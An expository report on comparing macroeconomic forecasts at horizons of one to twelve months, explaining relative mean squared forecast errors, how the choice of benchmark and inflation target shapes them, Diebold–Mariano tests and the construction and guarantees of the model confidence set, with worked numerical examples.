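# Model confidence sets and relative mean squared forecast errors: comparing macroeconomic forecasts from one to twelve months ahead

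## What is being compared: forecasts, horizons and squared errors

A forecast comparison in macroeconomics measures how well several methods would have predicted past values of an economic series, such as monthly inflation or the unemployment rate. The results usually go into one table, with a row for each method and a column for each horizon h, the number of months between the date of a forecast and the month it is about. Each cell gives the method's mean squared forecast error (MSFE) divided by that of a common benchmark. An asterisk marks a method that belongs to the model confidence set at that horizon. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, designed this set to contain the best method with a chosen probability. The figures below are imaginary, but the layout is standard.

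| Method | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (benchmark) | 1.00 | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| No change | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.06* | 0.97* |
| Factor model | 0.93* | 0.95* | 0.98* | 1.04* |
| Random forest | 0.90* | 0.94* | 0.91* | 0.88* |

The autoregression predicts inflation from its own recent values. The no-change forecast repeats the latest figure. A factor model condenses many economic series into a few common components and forecasts from those, and a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

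To help a reader choose a method for each horizon, the table's ratios rank the methods on the months that were scored, and its asterisks help show whether a lead is more than luck. The two can seem to disagree. One month ahead, the random forest's MSFE is 10% below the benchmark's, and the benchmark has no asterisk. Twelve months ahead, the gap is 12%, yet all four methods have an asterisk. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026), which tests a technique for picking a few useful predictors from many, has a real table of this kind for US inflation at the same four horizons. It uses shaded cells instead of asterisks, and its ratios are of root MSFEs.

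### Replaying the past month by month

Researchers usually test forecasting methods on past data, in a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, rather than wait years for the outcomes of genuine forecasts. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) ran one on 170 monthly US series in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*. Starting from December 1984, a date used in their paper, the researcher estimates each method only on data through that month and forecasts January 1985 (h = 1), March (h = 3), June (h = 6) and December (h = 12). The researcher then adds January's figure to the data, re-estimates each method and forecasts February, April, July and the following January. This continues until the data run out, and the researcher then compares each forecast with the outcome for its month.

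Any choice that depends on data must also be made inside this loop. Marcellino and colleagues used statistical criteria to choose the number of past months in some of their equations, and they repeated the choice at every date. Repeating such choices takes a lot of computing time with more demanding methods. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, re-estimated their models as the data grew but re-tuned the settings only every two years.

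The evaluation period consists of the months whose outcomes are used to score the forecasts, and n, the number of those months, can differ between columns. Marcellino and colleagues began forecasting most series in January 1979 and had data to December 2002, so their last usable forecast date was earlier for longer horizons, which left 285 forecasts at three months and 276 at twelve. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues scored 456 months, January 1980 to December 2017, at every horizon.

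The forecasts are called "pseudo" because the researcher already has the outcomes. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) describes two ways in which later information can leak into such forecasts. The first is through data revisions. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a data file downloaded today contains numbers that no forecaster had at the time. The data in *Broken Adaptive Ridge*, for instance, all come from the June 2026 release, including those behind the forecasts for 1990. The remedy is to use vintages, which are archived copies of the data as they stood in each month. The second, newer leak is through large forecasting models pretrained on huge collections of time series. These models may have been trained on the outcomes they are supposed to predict, and cutting off the input data in December 1984 does not prevent this. Carriero and colleagues avoided both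 leaks by training first on simulated series only, then on further simulations and resampled data that drew only on the vintage available at each date.

### How much of the past to use

At each step the researcher must decide how far back the estimation data should go. An expanding window always starts at the first observation and grows by a month each time. A rolling window has a fixed length, so the oldest month drops out when a new one enters.

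A longer window gives steadier estimates, while a shorter one adapts faster if the economy has changed. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the variance of a rolling estimate as order 1/W, where W is the window's length, and concludes that no window is best in general. Simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) support this. A procedure for choosing the window from the data did about as well as the full sample when the simulated economy was stable. When the economy's relationships shifted, abruptly or smoothly, the procedure could lower the root MSFE by at least 0.28 relative to full-sample estimation. For actual monthly inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared rolling windows of 60 to 360 months with an expanding one and favoured 120 to 240 months. For a realized volatility series,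 the length hardly mattered beyond 250 observations.

Papers differ in the estimation window they use. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose an expanding window because flexible methods need a lot of data for stable estimates. *Broken Adaptive Ridge* uses rolling windows of 360 months (30 years) for forecasts up to 2000 and 492 months (41 years) after that, both much longer than the range that did best for inflation in the 2019 comparison. A row labelled "random forest" therefore shows the result for a method with a particular window, and a different window could change the ratio.

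### Two routes to month twelve

Suppose that an autoregression, estimated on past data, gives this rule for monthly inflation at an annual rate, in per cent:

next month's inflation = 1.5 + 0.5 × this month's inflation

If inflation is 5% now, the forecast for next month is 4%. Feeding that forecast back into the rule gives 3.5% for the second month and 3.25% for the third. A forecast made by applying one equation h times in this way is called an iterated forecast.

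A direct forecast has its own equation for each horizon. For h = 3, the researcher regresses inflation on its value three months earlier and applies the result once. If the one-month rule is correct, the direct and iterated forecasts are the same. The three-month equation then has a slope of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and an intercept of 2.625, and 2.625 + 0.125 × 5 is again 3.25. In practice the forecasts differ because the rule is an approximation and the coefficients are estimates. Iteration uses the data more efficiently, but an error in the one-month equation carries through to every later month. Direct estimation avoids this by fitting the relationship at the chosen horizon, but its coefficients are noisier.

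The equation for twelve months ahead is estimated on slightly fewer observations than the equation for one month ahead. In December 1984, it can use predictors only up to December 1983, because the outcomes twelve months after any later predictors are not yet known. *Broken Adaptive Ridge* uses a window of 360 months, which leaves 356 usable observations at h = 1 and 345 at h = 12.

Theorists have tended to prefer direct forecasts because they think simple autoregressions are unlikely to be correct. But in the 170 series that Marcellino and colleagues studied, iterated forecasts usually had the lower MSFE, by modest amounts, and their advantage grew with the horizon. For prices, wages and money, however, direct forecasts beat iterated ones from short autoregressions, though not from long ones. (Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report the study's overall result the other way round in a footnote,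 as slightly favouring direct forecasts.) Direct forecasting is nevertheless the norm for machine learning methods. A row of twelve ratios for such a method therefore describes twelve separately estimated equations, whose forecasts may not fit together into one plausible path for inflation.

Before comparing two tables, it also helps to check that they forecast the same target. In *Broken Adaptive Ridge*, "twelve months ahead" means the value in the twelfth month alone. For series such as consumer prices and industrial production, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast average growth over all twelve months. This is a different task because averaging smooths out a lot of monthly noise.

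### From errors to a test

The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. Squared-error loss, L(i,t), is the square of method i's error for month t, so a miss of two percentage points costs four times as much as a miss of one. The MSFE is the average of these losses over the n months of the evaluation period, and its square root, the RMSFE, is back in percentage points. To compare methods i and j, one takes the difference of their losses in the same month, the loss differential:

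d(ij,t) = L(i,t) − L(j,t)

A positive value means method i did worse that month. The next table shows six imaginary months at h = 1. Method 1 is the no-change forecast, and method 2 is the autoregression above with its coefficients held fixed. Inflation in the preceding December was 2%.

| Month | Inflation | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | L(1,t) | L(2,t) | d(12,t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
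| February | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| March | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| April | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| May | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| June | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

The no-change forecast has an MSFE of 2.00 and the autoregression has one of 1.42, so the autoregression's relative MSFE, with the no-change forecast as benchmark, is 0.71. A different benchmark would give a different ratio from the same errors. Most of the 29% reduction comes from April, which accounts for 3.00 of the differentials' total of 3.50. Without April, the two MSFEs would be 1.60 and 1.50.

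Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, supplied the usual way of judging such a gap. Their t-statistic is the mean differential divided by its estimated standard error:

t(ij) = mean of d(ij,t) ÷ standard error of that mean

In the example, the differentials have a standard deviation of 1.42. If they are uncorrelated from month to month, the standard error of their mean is 1.42 divided by the square root of 6, or 0.58, and the t-statistic is about 1.0. With six observations, the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level is about 2.6, so these months are compatible with the two methods being equally accurate on average. With the same mean and spread, the difference would become significant after roughly two years of data.

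This tests the hypothesis that the two methods have the same expected loss. It compares the average loss differential with how much that average would vary by chance. Neither method has to be a true description of the economy, and the loss need not be squared error. The errors of the two methods may also be correlated, as they nearly always are, because a surprise in inflation affects every forecast at once. Working with differentials removes these shared errors from the comparison. In May, for example, both methods missed by two points, so the differential was zero. Correlation over time needs more care, because forecasts more than one month ahead overlap. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found that when this correlation is strong, the test can fail to detect that a naive benchmark is inferior.

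### Too many pairs

This is enough for two methods, but soon not for a larger table, because m methods form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The four methods in the opening table form 6 pairs, and 20 methods form 190. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list 46 models, which form 1,035 pairs.

Suppose that 20 methods are all equally good, so that every rejection is a mistake. Comparing every pair at one horizon takes 190 tests, which at the 5% level yield 9.5 false rejections on average. The overlap between pairs does not change this average, but it does make the mistakes cluster, because a method with a lucky run appears in 19 of the pairs and may seem to beat several rivals at once. Over twelve horizons there are 2,280 tests and 114 expected false rejections, so a researcher who looks for a winner will probably find one even though no method is better than the others.

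A common way to reduce the number of tests is to compare each method with a single benchmark. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), on Canadian inflation and unemployment, takes the better of two traditional models at each horizon and tests four machine learning methods against it. With 20 methods, using one benchmark cuts the number of tests from 190 to 19 and the expected number of false rejections to about one. But if eight methods beat the benchmark, those 19 tests don't help to choose among the eight.

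The full 190 pairwise results may not produce a ranking either. Method A may be significantly better than C while B is indistinguishable from both, which leaves it unclear whether B belongs with the best. Hansen and colleagues point out that p-values from many pairwise comparisons do not support claims of significance in the usual sense. Their alternative starts from the hypothesis that all the methods in a group have the same expected loss.

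## Relative errors: how the ratios are computed and what the benchmark does to them

The cells of a table show ratios, but the tests behind its asterisks use the losses themselves. Dividing every MSFE in a column by the benchmark's MSFE doesn't change the ranking of the methods or the tests between them. The choice of benchmark does affect how good the methods look, and with a different benchmark, a gain that grew with the horizon can shrink with it instead.

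### The formula and its units

For a method i, a benchmark b and a horizon h,

relative MSFE(i,h) = MSFE(i,h) ÷ MSFE(b,h)

Both MSFEs must cover the same months. Suppose the autoregression in the six-month example above had no forecast for April, the month with the largest surprise. Its MSFE over the other five months is 1.50. Dividing this by the no-change forecast's MSFE for all six months, 2.00, gives 0.75. On the five months that both methods forecast, the ratio is 1.50 ÷ 1.60, or 0.94. Most of the apparent gain comes from leaving April out of only one of the two MSFEs.

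Many papers print the ratio of RMSFEs instead, which is the square root of the relative MSFE. An RMSFE ratio of 0.90 is an MSFE ratio of 0.81, so one paper's "10% gain" and another's "19% gain" can be the same result. For small gains, the MSFE figure is almost exactly double, so an RMSFE ratio of 0.98 means a 2% gain in RMSFE and a 4% gain in MSFE. The random forest's 0.88 at twelve months in the opening table would be 0.94 as an RMSFE ratio.

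Some papers use a third unit, the out-of-sample R². Goulet Coulombe and colleagues divide each squared error by the variance of the outcomes over the evaluation period and subtract the result from 1. The average over the months is 1 minus a relative MSFE whose benchmark is the mean of the outcomes. No forecaster could have used that benchmark, because it depends on months that had not yet happened. They find that nonlinear methods add up to 23 points to this R². To convert that gain into an MSFE relative to the simpler model's, a reader needs to know the simpler model's MSFE as a share of the variance. If that share was 90%, a gain of 23 points lowers it to 67%, and the ratio is 0.74. If it was 50%, the ratio is 0.54.

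### A published table

The appendix to the same paper follows the usual layout. It has one table for each of five US series, with a row for each model and columns for horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. One block of columns covers the full evaluation period and another only recessions. Here are four rows from the full-period block for consumer price inflation, without their asterisks.

| Model | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 9 | h = 12 | h = 24 |
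|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (RMSFE) | 0.0312 | 0.0257 | 0.0194 | 0.0187 | 0.0188 |
| Factor model | 0.960 | 0.973 | 1.024 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Random forest on factors | 0.936 | 0.907 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.909 |
| Kernel ridge on past inflation | 0.931 | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.942 |

The top row gives the benchmark's RMSFE in the units of the series, and each row below it gives a model's RMSFE divided by the benchmark's. The benchmark's own ratio would always be 1.00, so reporting its RMSFE instead is more informative. A reader can multiply any model's ratio by this figure to recover the model's absolute error.

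Unlike those in the opening example, the asterisks in these tables mark Diebold–Mariano tests of one model against the benchmark. The tables show the model confidence set separately. Readers may want to check that the tests and the ratios use the same benchmark, because the paper's text at one point names the factor model as the reference for the tests. But the factor model's own row has asterisks, so the reference in the tables must be the autoregression.

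A reader can switch to any benchmark that has a row in the table without the original forecasts. The new ratio is the method's printed ratio divided by the new benchmark's printed ratio. At 24 months, the printed ratios are 0.909 for the random forest and 0.880 for the factor model. The random forest's RMSFE is therefore 9% below the autoregression's but about 3% above the factor model's, since 0.909 ÷ 0.880 is 1.03.

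### Why a ratio can fall as forecasting gets harder

A simple model shows how the benchmark shapes a whole row. Let x(t) be inflation's deviation from its long-run mean in month t, and suppose it follows a first-order autoregression:

x(t+1) = φ · x(t) + shock

The coefficient φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1 and measures persistence. The shocks are unpredictable, and the series is stationary, which here means that its mean and variance stay the same over time. To keep the algebra short, let the variance of x be 1.

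Applying the equation h times gives x(t+h) as φ^h · x(t) plus the effects of the shocks after month t. Those shocks are unpredictable, so the optimal forecast is φ^h · x(t). The variance of x(t+h) is 1, and the forecast accounts for φ^(2h) of it. The rest comes from the shocks, so the optimal forecast has an MSFE of 1 − φ^(2h).

The no-change forecast is x(t) itself. Its error is the difference between two values of the series h months apart. Each value has variance 1 and their correlation is φ^h, so the MSFE is 1 + 1 − 2φ^h, or 2(1 − φ^h).

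A forecaster who always predicts the long-run mean makes an error of x(t+h), with an MSFE of 1 at every horizon.

Since 1 − φ^(2h) equals (1 − φ^h)(1 + φ^h), the ratios simplify:

optimal ÷ no-change = (1 + φ^h) ÷ 2

optimal ÷ mean = 1 − φ^(2h)

With φ = 0.9 the numbers are as follows.

| | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE, optimal | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| MSFE, no-change | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
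| MSFE, long-run mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal ÷ no-change | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Optimal ÷ mean | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mean ÷ no-change | 5.00 | 1.85 | 1.07 | 0.70 |

The optimal forecast's gain over the no-change forecast grows from 5% at one month to 36% at twelve, while its gain over the mean shrinks from 81% to 8%. Both rows describe the same forecaster, who knows the true equation and uses it perfectly at every horizon. The gains change because today's inflation is a less useful guide at longer horizons. After twelve months, only 28% of today's deviation from the mean remains on average, but the no-change forecast assumes that all of it does.

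In the last row, a forecaster who ignores all current data and repeats the long-run mean has an MSFE 30% below that of the no-change forecast at twelve months. In a published table this would look like a respectable gain, but the forecaster needs to know only the mean. So when ratios against a no-change benchmark fall steadily as the horizon lengthens, the reason may be that the benchmark is getting worse, and readers should rule this out before crediting the method.

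How fast the ratio falls depends on how persistent inflation is. With φ = 0.5, it starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.51 by six months. If inflation is a random walk (φ = 1), the no-change forecast is optimal and no method can achieve a ratio below 1 at any horizon. Real series lie between these two cases, and their persistence can change.

An autoregression is a safer benchmark in this respect. Its estimated coefficients capture how quickly inflation returns to its mean, so its forecasts move towards the mean as the horizon grows. In the example above, the optimal forecast's ratio against a well-estimated autoregression would be close to 1 in every column. But the autoregression's coefficients contain estimation error, and its estimated mean can be badly out of date after a shift in average inflation, whereas a no-change forecast adjusts immediately.

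### Two no-change forecasts and one disagreement

The choice of benchmark contributed to a dispute about the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. *Forecasting inflation* (Stock and Watson, 1999) concluded that forecasts from a conventional Phillips curve beat both autoregressions and a random walk. *Are Phillips curves useful for forecasting inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) concluded that no existing version beat a naive forecast. Both papers studied US inflation a year ahead and used a no-change forecast as a benchmark.

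Stock and Watson's "no change" benchmark was last month's inflation rate, while Atkeson and Ohanian's was the rate over the past year. Hansen and colleagues found this difference and included both benchmarks in one comparison. The RMSFEs below are theirs, for consumer prices from January 1984 to September 1996, and the relative MSFEs are calculated from them.

| Forecast | RMSFE | Relative to last month's rate | Relative to last year's rate |
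|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's rate | 2.140 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Last year's rate | 1.207 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Autoregression | 1.330 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| Phillips curve | 1.388 | 0.42 | 1.32 |

The same Phillips curve forecasts have an MSFE 58% below that of one no-change forecast and 32% above that of the other. The pattern is the same for the other price measure, the deflator for consumer spending, where the Phillips curve's relative MSFE is 0.44 against the first no-change forecast and 1.71 against the second.

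Their likely explanation for the gap is that one month's inflation is a noisy measure of the underlying rate. To see how much this can matter, suppose the underlying rate is constant and each month's inflation differs from it by independent noise with variance s². The target is average inflation over the next twelve months, whose noise has variance s²/12. A forecast equal to last month's rate includes that month's full noise, so its MSFE is s² + s²/12. A forecast equal to last year's rate averages the noise over twelve months, so its MSFE is s²/12 + s²/12. The first MSFE is 6.5 times the second. In the data the factor is 3.1, which is plausible because movements in the underlying rate add to both errors.

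This reconciles the two papers for the years after 1984, but last month's rate was the weaker benchmark. Beating it is little evidence that unemployment data improve forecasts, because the autoregression, which uses none, beat it by slightly more than the Phillips curve did. For 1970 to 1983 the choice of benchmark mattered less, because the Phillips curve beat both, with a relative MSFE of 0.64 against last month's rate and 0.89 against last year's.

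### What "inflation h months ahead" means

The numerator also depends on a definition. If P(t) is the price index in month t, papers use at least three targets under the same column heading:

- **Single-month inflation** is the change in prices from month t+h−1 to month t+h.
- **Average inflation** is the change from month t to month t+h, divided by h.
- **Year-on-year inflation** is the change from month t+h−12 to month t+h.

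Single-month and average inflation are the same at h = 1. Average and year-on-year inflation are the same at h = 12, apart from scaling and the use of logarithms. Otherwise, the three measures are different forecasting targets.

In the average-inflation table from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, the autoregression's RMSFE falls from 0.0312 at one month to 0.0187 at twelve, although the more distant future is harder to predict. The error falls because averaging smooths out monthly noise. For single-month inflation in a stationary series, the error of a good forecast would rise with the horizon or level off.

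Year-on-year inflation is partly known in advance at horizons shorter than twelve months. One month ahead, eleven of the twelve monthly changes have already happened, and the forecaster has to predict only the last. Three months ahead, nine have happened, and twelve months ahead, none have. (Publication delays reduce these numbers slightly.) Absolute errors are therefore small at short horizons, and a benchmark that ignores the known months is easy to beat.

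The next table shows how much these definitions matter for the autoregression with φ = 0.9. It gives the optimal forecast's relative MSFE for several combinations of target and benchmark, with year-on-year inflation taken as the average of twelve monthly rates.

| Target | Benchmark | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single month | Long-run mean | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
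| Average over h months | Long-run mean | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Year-on-year | Latest year-on-year rate | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Year-on-year | Latest monthly rate, continued | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

At twelve months, changing the target from a single month to an average reduces the ratio against the mean from 0.92 to 0.58. The average includes the next few months, which are easier to predict.

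The two year-on-year rows have the same target and the same forecaster, and a paper could call either benchmark a random walk. The first benchmark assumes that the year-on-year rate will stay where it is, while the second keeps the monthly changes that have already happened and assumes that the latest monthly rate will continue. As the horizon lengthens, the optimal forecast's gain shrinks against the first benchmark and grows against the second.

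### The Dutch study

This matters in *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025, forthcoming in the *International Journal of Central Banking*). The paper uses 129 monthly series and about 60 model variants to forecast year-on-year inflation in the Netherlands one to twelve months ahead for 2010 to 2023. The four targets are headline inflation, core inflation (which excludes energy and food), services inflation and non-energy industrial goods inflation.

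They produce each forecast in two ways, as a direct forecast of the year-on-year rate and as a path average. A path-average forecast predicts each monthly change from month t+1 to month t+h separately, adds these changes to the current price level, and compares the result with the price level twelve months before the target month:

path-average forecast = 100 × (predicted price level in month t+h − price level in month t+h−12) ÷ price level in month t+h−12

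For horizons up to twelve months, the earlier price level is already known. The path-average method therefore gets the completed part of the year exactly right, while a direct equation estimates it from its predictors.

Path averages were more accurate than direct forecasts overall. For headline inflation, direct forecasts were not significantly more accurate at any horizon over the full period. Results for core and services inflation were more mixed. The difference between the two approaches was greatest for ridge regression, a linear method that handles many predictors by shrinking their coefficients towards zero. It was the worst machine learning method with direct forecasts and the best with path averages.

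In a February 2025 version of the paper, Berben and colleagues note that the two approaches should give fairly similar results in linear models, which makes the ridge result surprising. They also report that earlier work found that direct forecasts were usually more accurate for US consumer prices. The known months may explain part of the Dutch result, but they can't explain all of it, because for headline and industrial goods inflation the advantage of path averages, measured in R², was larger at longer horizons, where fewer months are known.

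The study's main ratios are of RMSFEs, and machine learning's gains are larger at six to twelve months than at shorter horizons. The largest reduction in RMSFE is 48%, equivalent to a relative MSFE of 0.27. The benchmark is a random walk with drift in monthly inflation. It adds a constant to the latest seasonally adjusted monthly rate and accumulates the result into a year-on-year forecast. Apart from the constant, this is the benchmark in the last row of the table above, where the optimal forecast's advantage grows with the horizon by construction.

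In RMSFE terms, the optimal forecast's gain in that row rises from 3% at one month to 19% at twelve. Monthly inflation is often less persistent than φ = 0.9 implies, and with φ = 0.5 the gain rises from 13% to 55%. The benchmark alone could therefore produce a slope as steep as the one in the Dutch study, even if the machine learning models captured only inflation's tendency to return to its mean.

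The benchmark was chosen from six simple forecasts, including autoregressions and both kinds of random walk, because it had the lowest RMSFE most often, in 23 of 48 combinations of target and horizon. It is therefore not an obviously weak choice, but another simple forecast was better in the other 25 combinations. The count also pools all twelve horizons, so the benchmark could be strong at short horizons, where it makes full use of the known months, and weak at long ones.

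The benchmark alone doesn't explain some of the results. For headline inflation over the full period, most models did worse than the benchmark, although the same arithmetic should have helped them. Headline inflation peaked at 17.1% in September 2022, and Berben and colleagues suggest that their predictors included too little information on energy and food prices to capture such swings. A method that expects inflation to return to its past average will also do badly during a long surge. Before the pandemic, the models' performance on headline inflation improved with the horizon, as expected from the arithmetic.

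The Dutch central bank's own forecasts, published for horizons of up to ten months, are a stronger and more informative benchmark than the random walk. Over the full period, no machine learning model beat them by a meaningful and statistically significant margin for core or services inflation, where gains over the random walk were most widespread. Two models beat them at some horizons for industrial goods. The bank's forecasters have an advantage because they can allow for tax changes the government has already announced, and the comparison uses only the four months a year in which they forecast. Even so, the results suggest that much of the gain over the random walk reflects the random walk's weakness as a benchmark.

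The choice of benchmark does not affect comparisons within a column. Ridge regression would have the same lead over random forests, and path averages the same lead over direct forecasts, with any benchmark, because both methods' errors are divided by the same benchmark error. The choice of benchmark casts doubt only on the size of the gains and how they change across horizons.

A table can reduce this doubt by including several simple forecasts as rows: an autoregression, the latest monthly rate, the latest annual rate and a long-run mean. Readers can then change the benchmark themselves. The table could also divide by the error of the best simple forecast at each horizon, much as the Canadian study mentioned earlier did with two traditional models. That is a demanding standard, since nobody knew in advance which simple forecast would be best.

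### Before reading a cell

Four things determine what a ratio means: its unit, its benchmark, its target and the absolute MSFE behind it, which is the easiest to overlook. In the US data from Hansen and colleagues, the Phillips curve's MSFE fell by 72%, from 6.95 in 1970–1983 to 1.93 in 1984–1996, because inflation became much less volatile. Its relative MSFE against last year's rate still rose from 0.89 to 1.32, because the benchmark's MSFE fell by 81%. A reader who saw only the ratios might wrongly conclude that the Phillips curve's forecasts had become worse.

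In the table from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, the random forest has an RMSFE ratio of 0.868 at twelve months, and squaring it gives a relative MSFE of 0.75. The benchmark is an autoregression, which avoids the decay of a no-change forecast. The factor model is a stronger benchmark here, and the random forest's relative MSFE against it is 0.94. The target is average inflation over twelve months, so these figures are not comparable with twelve-month results for single-month inflation.

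The benchmark autoregression has an RMSFE of 0.0187. The paper's formula defines the target as average growth per month, but a typical error of 1.9% a month would be implausible for US consumer prices, so the figures are presumably annual rates. If so, the typical error is 1.87 percentage points for the autoregression and 1.62 for the random forest. The "25% gain" in MSFE therefore reduces the typical error in forecasting annual inflation by a quarter of a percentage point.

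## How the model confidence set is built

A cut of a quarter of a percentage point in the typical forecast error could reflect a better method or a few lucky months. Researchers can use the model confidence set (MCS) to judge this for all the methods at once, without choosing a benchmark. They compute a separate set from the losses at each horizon, so a table with twelve horizons has twelve sets.

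### The best set

The MCS is an estimate of something unknown, the best set. Let μ(ij) be the expected value of the loss differential d(ij,t). Hansen and colleagues define the best set as follows:

best set = every method i in the candidate set with μ(ij) ≤ 0 against every other candidate j

The best set contains every method for which no other candidate has a lower expected loss. If four methods have expected squared errors of 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.40, the best set consists of the first two. The third method may have the lowest MSFE in a particular evaluation period, but that does not put it in the best set.

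This definition does not require any model to be true. Even if all four methods describe the economy badly, the best set has at least one member, because some method must have the lowest expected loss. Membership also depends on which methods are compared. If a researcher adds a fifth method with an expected squared error of 0.90, it becomes the only member of the best set, and the first two drop out even though their forecasts have not changed.

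Expected loss reflects the error in estimating a method's coefficients from limited data. A correct model with many coefficients can therefore have a higher expected loss than a simple model that is wrong. In *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, Bauer and Kazak (2025) prefer "method" to "model" partly because forecasts depend on estimates.

The definition assumes that μ(ij) stays the same throughout the evaluation period. The losses may rise and fall, as long as the expected differences between them do not change. This is a strong assumption for US inflation. In the data discussed above, the Phillips curve predicted inflation more accurately than last year's inflation rate did in 1970–1983, but less accurately in 1984–1996. Hansen and colleagues built separate sets for the two periods.

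In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) simulate a case where the differences do change, with one forecaster that gets worse over time, one that has a constant bias and one that improves. Which forecaster has the lowest average expected loss depends on when the evaluation stops: it is the worsening one up to period 153, the constantly biased one from then until period 549, and the improving one after that.

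Bauer and Kazak define a separate best set for each state of the economy, such as calm and crisis. Two methods can have the same expected loss overall while each is better in one of the states. A forecaster can use this difference only if they know the state when they make the forecast.

### Test, remove, repeat

To estimate the best set, the researcher starts with all the candidates and removes them one at a time. Each round tests equal predictive ability, the hypothesis that μ(ij) = 0 for every pair of methods still in the comparison. The algorithm has four steps:

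1. Start with the full candidate set.
2. Test equal predictive ability among the remaining methods at level α.
3. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining methods form the MCS.
4. If the test rejects, remove the worst method according to an elimination rule and go back to step 2.

The test measures how far apart the methods are with a statistic such as the range statistic, which is the largest absolute t-statistic among all pairs of remaining methods. The method judged worst is the one with the strongest evidence against it, which is not always the one with the highest MSFE.

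Here is how the algorithm could produce the one-month column of the table that opened the report, with α at 10% and imaginary p-values.

| Round | Methods in the test | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 0.01 | Remove the no-change forecast |
| 2 | Autoregression, factor model, random forest | 0.06 | Remove the autoregression |
| 3 | Factor model, random forest | 0.41 | Stop |

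The factor model and the random forest remain, so only they get asterisks. If the first test at twelve months had a p-value of 0.30, the procedure would stop immediately and all four methods would get asterisks.

With m candidates the procedure takes at most m − 1 tests, so 20 methods need at most 19 instead of 190.

Econometricians already used a similar sequence in the trace test, which is used to count the long-run relationships among several series. The hypotheses in that test have a natural order, but Hansen and colleagues point out that forecasting methods do not, so the elimination rule determines the order.

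Bernardi and Catania (2014), in *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, call the surviving methods the "superior set of models". This can be confused with "the set of superior objects", which is Hansen and colleagues' term for the unknown best set.

### What the procedure guarantees

Hansen and colleagues assume that the test and the elimination rule have certain properties for any group of candidates. As the number of months n grows:

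- if all the methods in the group are equally good, the test rejects with a probability of at most α;
- if they are not, the probability that the test rejects tends to 1;
- if they are not, the probability that the elimination rule picks a member of the best set tends to 0.

Their main theorem follows from these assumptions. In the limit, the MCS contains the whole best set with probability at least 1 − α, and the probability that any given inferior method survives tends to 0. If there is only one best method, the probability that the MCS consists of that method alone tends to 1.

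Suppose that 3 of 20 candidates are tied for best, that α is 10% and that the evaluation period is very long. Each of the first 17 tests includes at least one inferior method, so the hypothesis of equal predictive ability is false. The test correctly rejects it, and the elimination rule removes an inferior method. The 18th test compares only the three best methods, so the hypothesis is true for the first time. With a probability of at least 90%, the test does not reject it and the procedure stops with exactly these three methods.

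If the procedure removes one of the best methods, it may go on to remove a second. But it can remove the second only after the first, so this does not raise the probability of removing at least one. That probability is at most 10%, however many tests came before. By contrast, a researcher who ran 19 independent tests of true hypotheses at the 10% level would have an 86% chance of making at least one false rejection.

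Statisticians call the probability of at least one false rejection the familywise error rate. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives a general version of the argument. It centres on the "critical case", in which a procedure has rejected every false hypothesis and no true one. For the MCS, this is when only the best set remains. Controlling the error rate in the critical case is enough to control it for the whole procedure if the procedure is also monotonic, meaning that when it makes no false rejection in the critical case, it makes none earlier either.

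The procedure cannot remove the last remaining method because there is nothing left to compare it with. When there is a single best method, coverage therefore approaches 100% as the evaluation period lengthens, even with α at 10%. The 1 − α level is a minimum, and it matters most when several methods tie for best.

A simpler way to get the same coverage is to test each of the m methods against all the others at level α/m. For 20 methods and an α of 10%, each test would have a level of 0.5%. Hansen and colleagues object that such strict tests lose a lot of power, so more of the inferior methods stay in the set.

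The guarantee covers the whole set of best methods at once. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, contrast this with a weaker guarantee, that each best method has a 1 − α chance of being included. Suppose five methods tie for best and a procedure drops each of them in 10% of samples, but never two at once. Each method stays in 90% of samples, but all five stay in only 50%.

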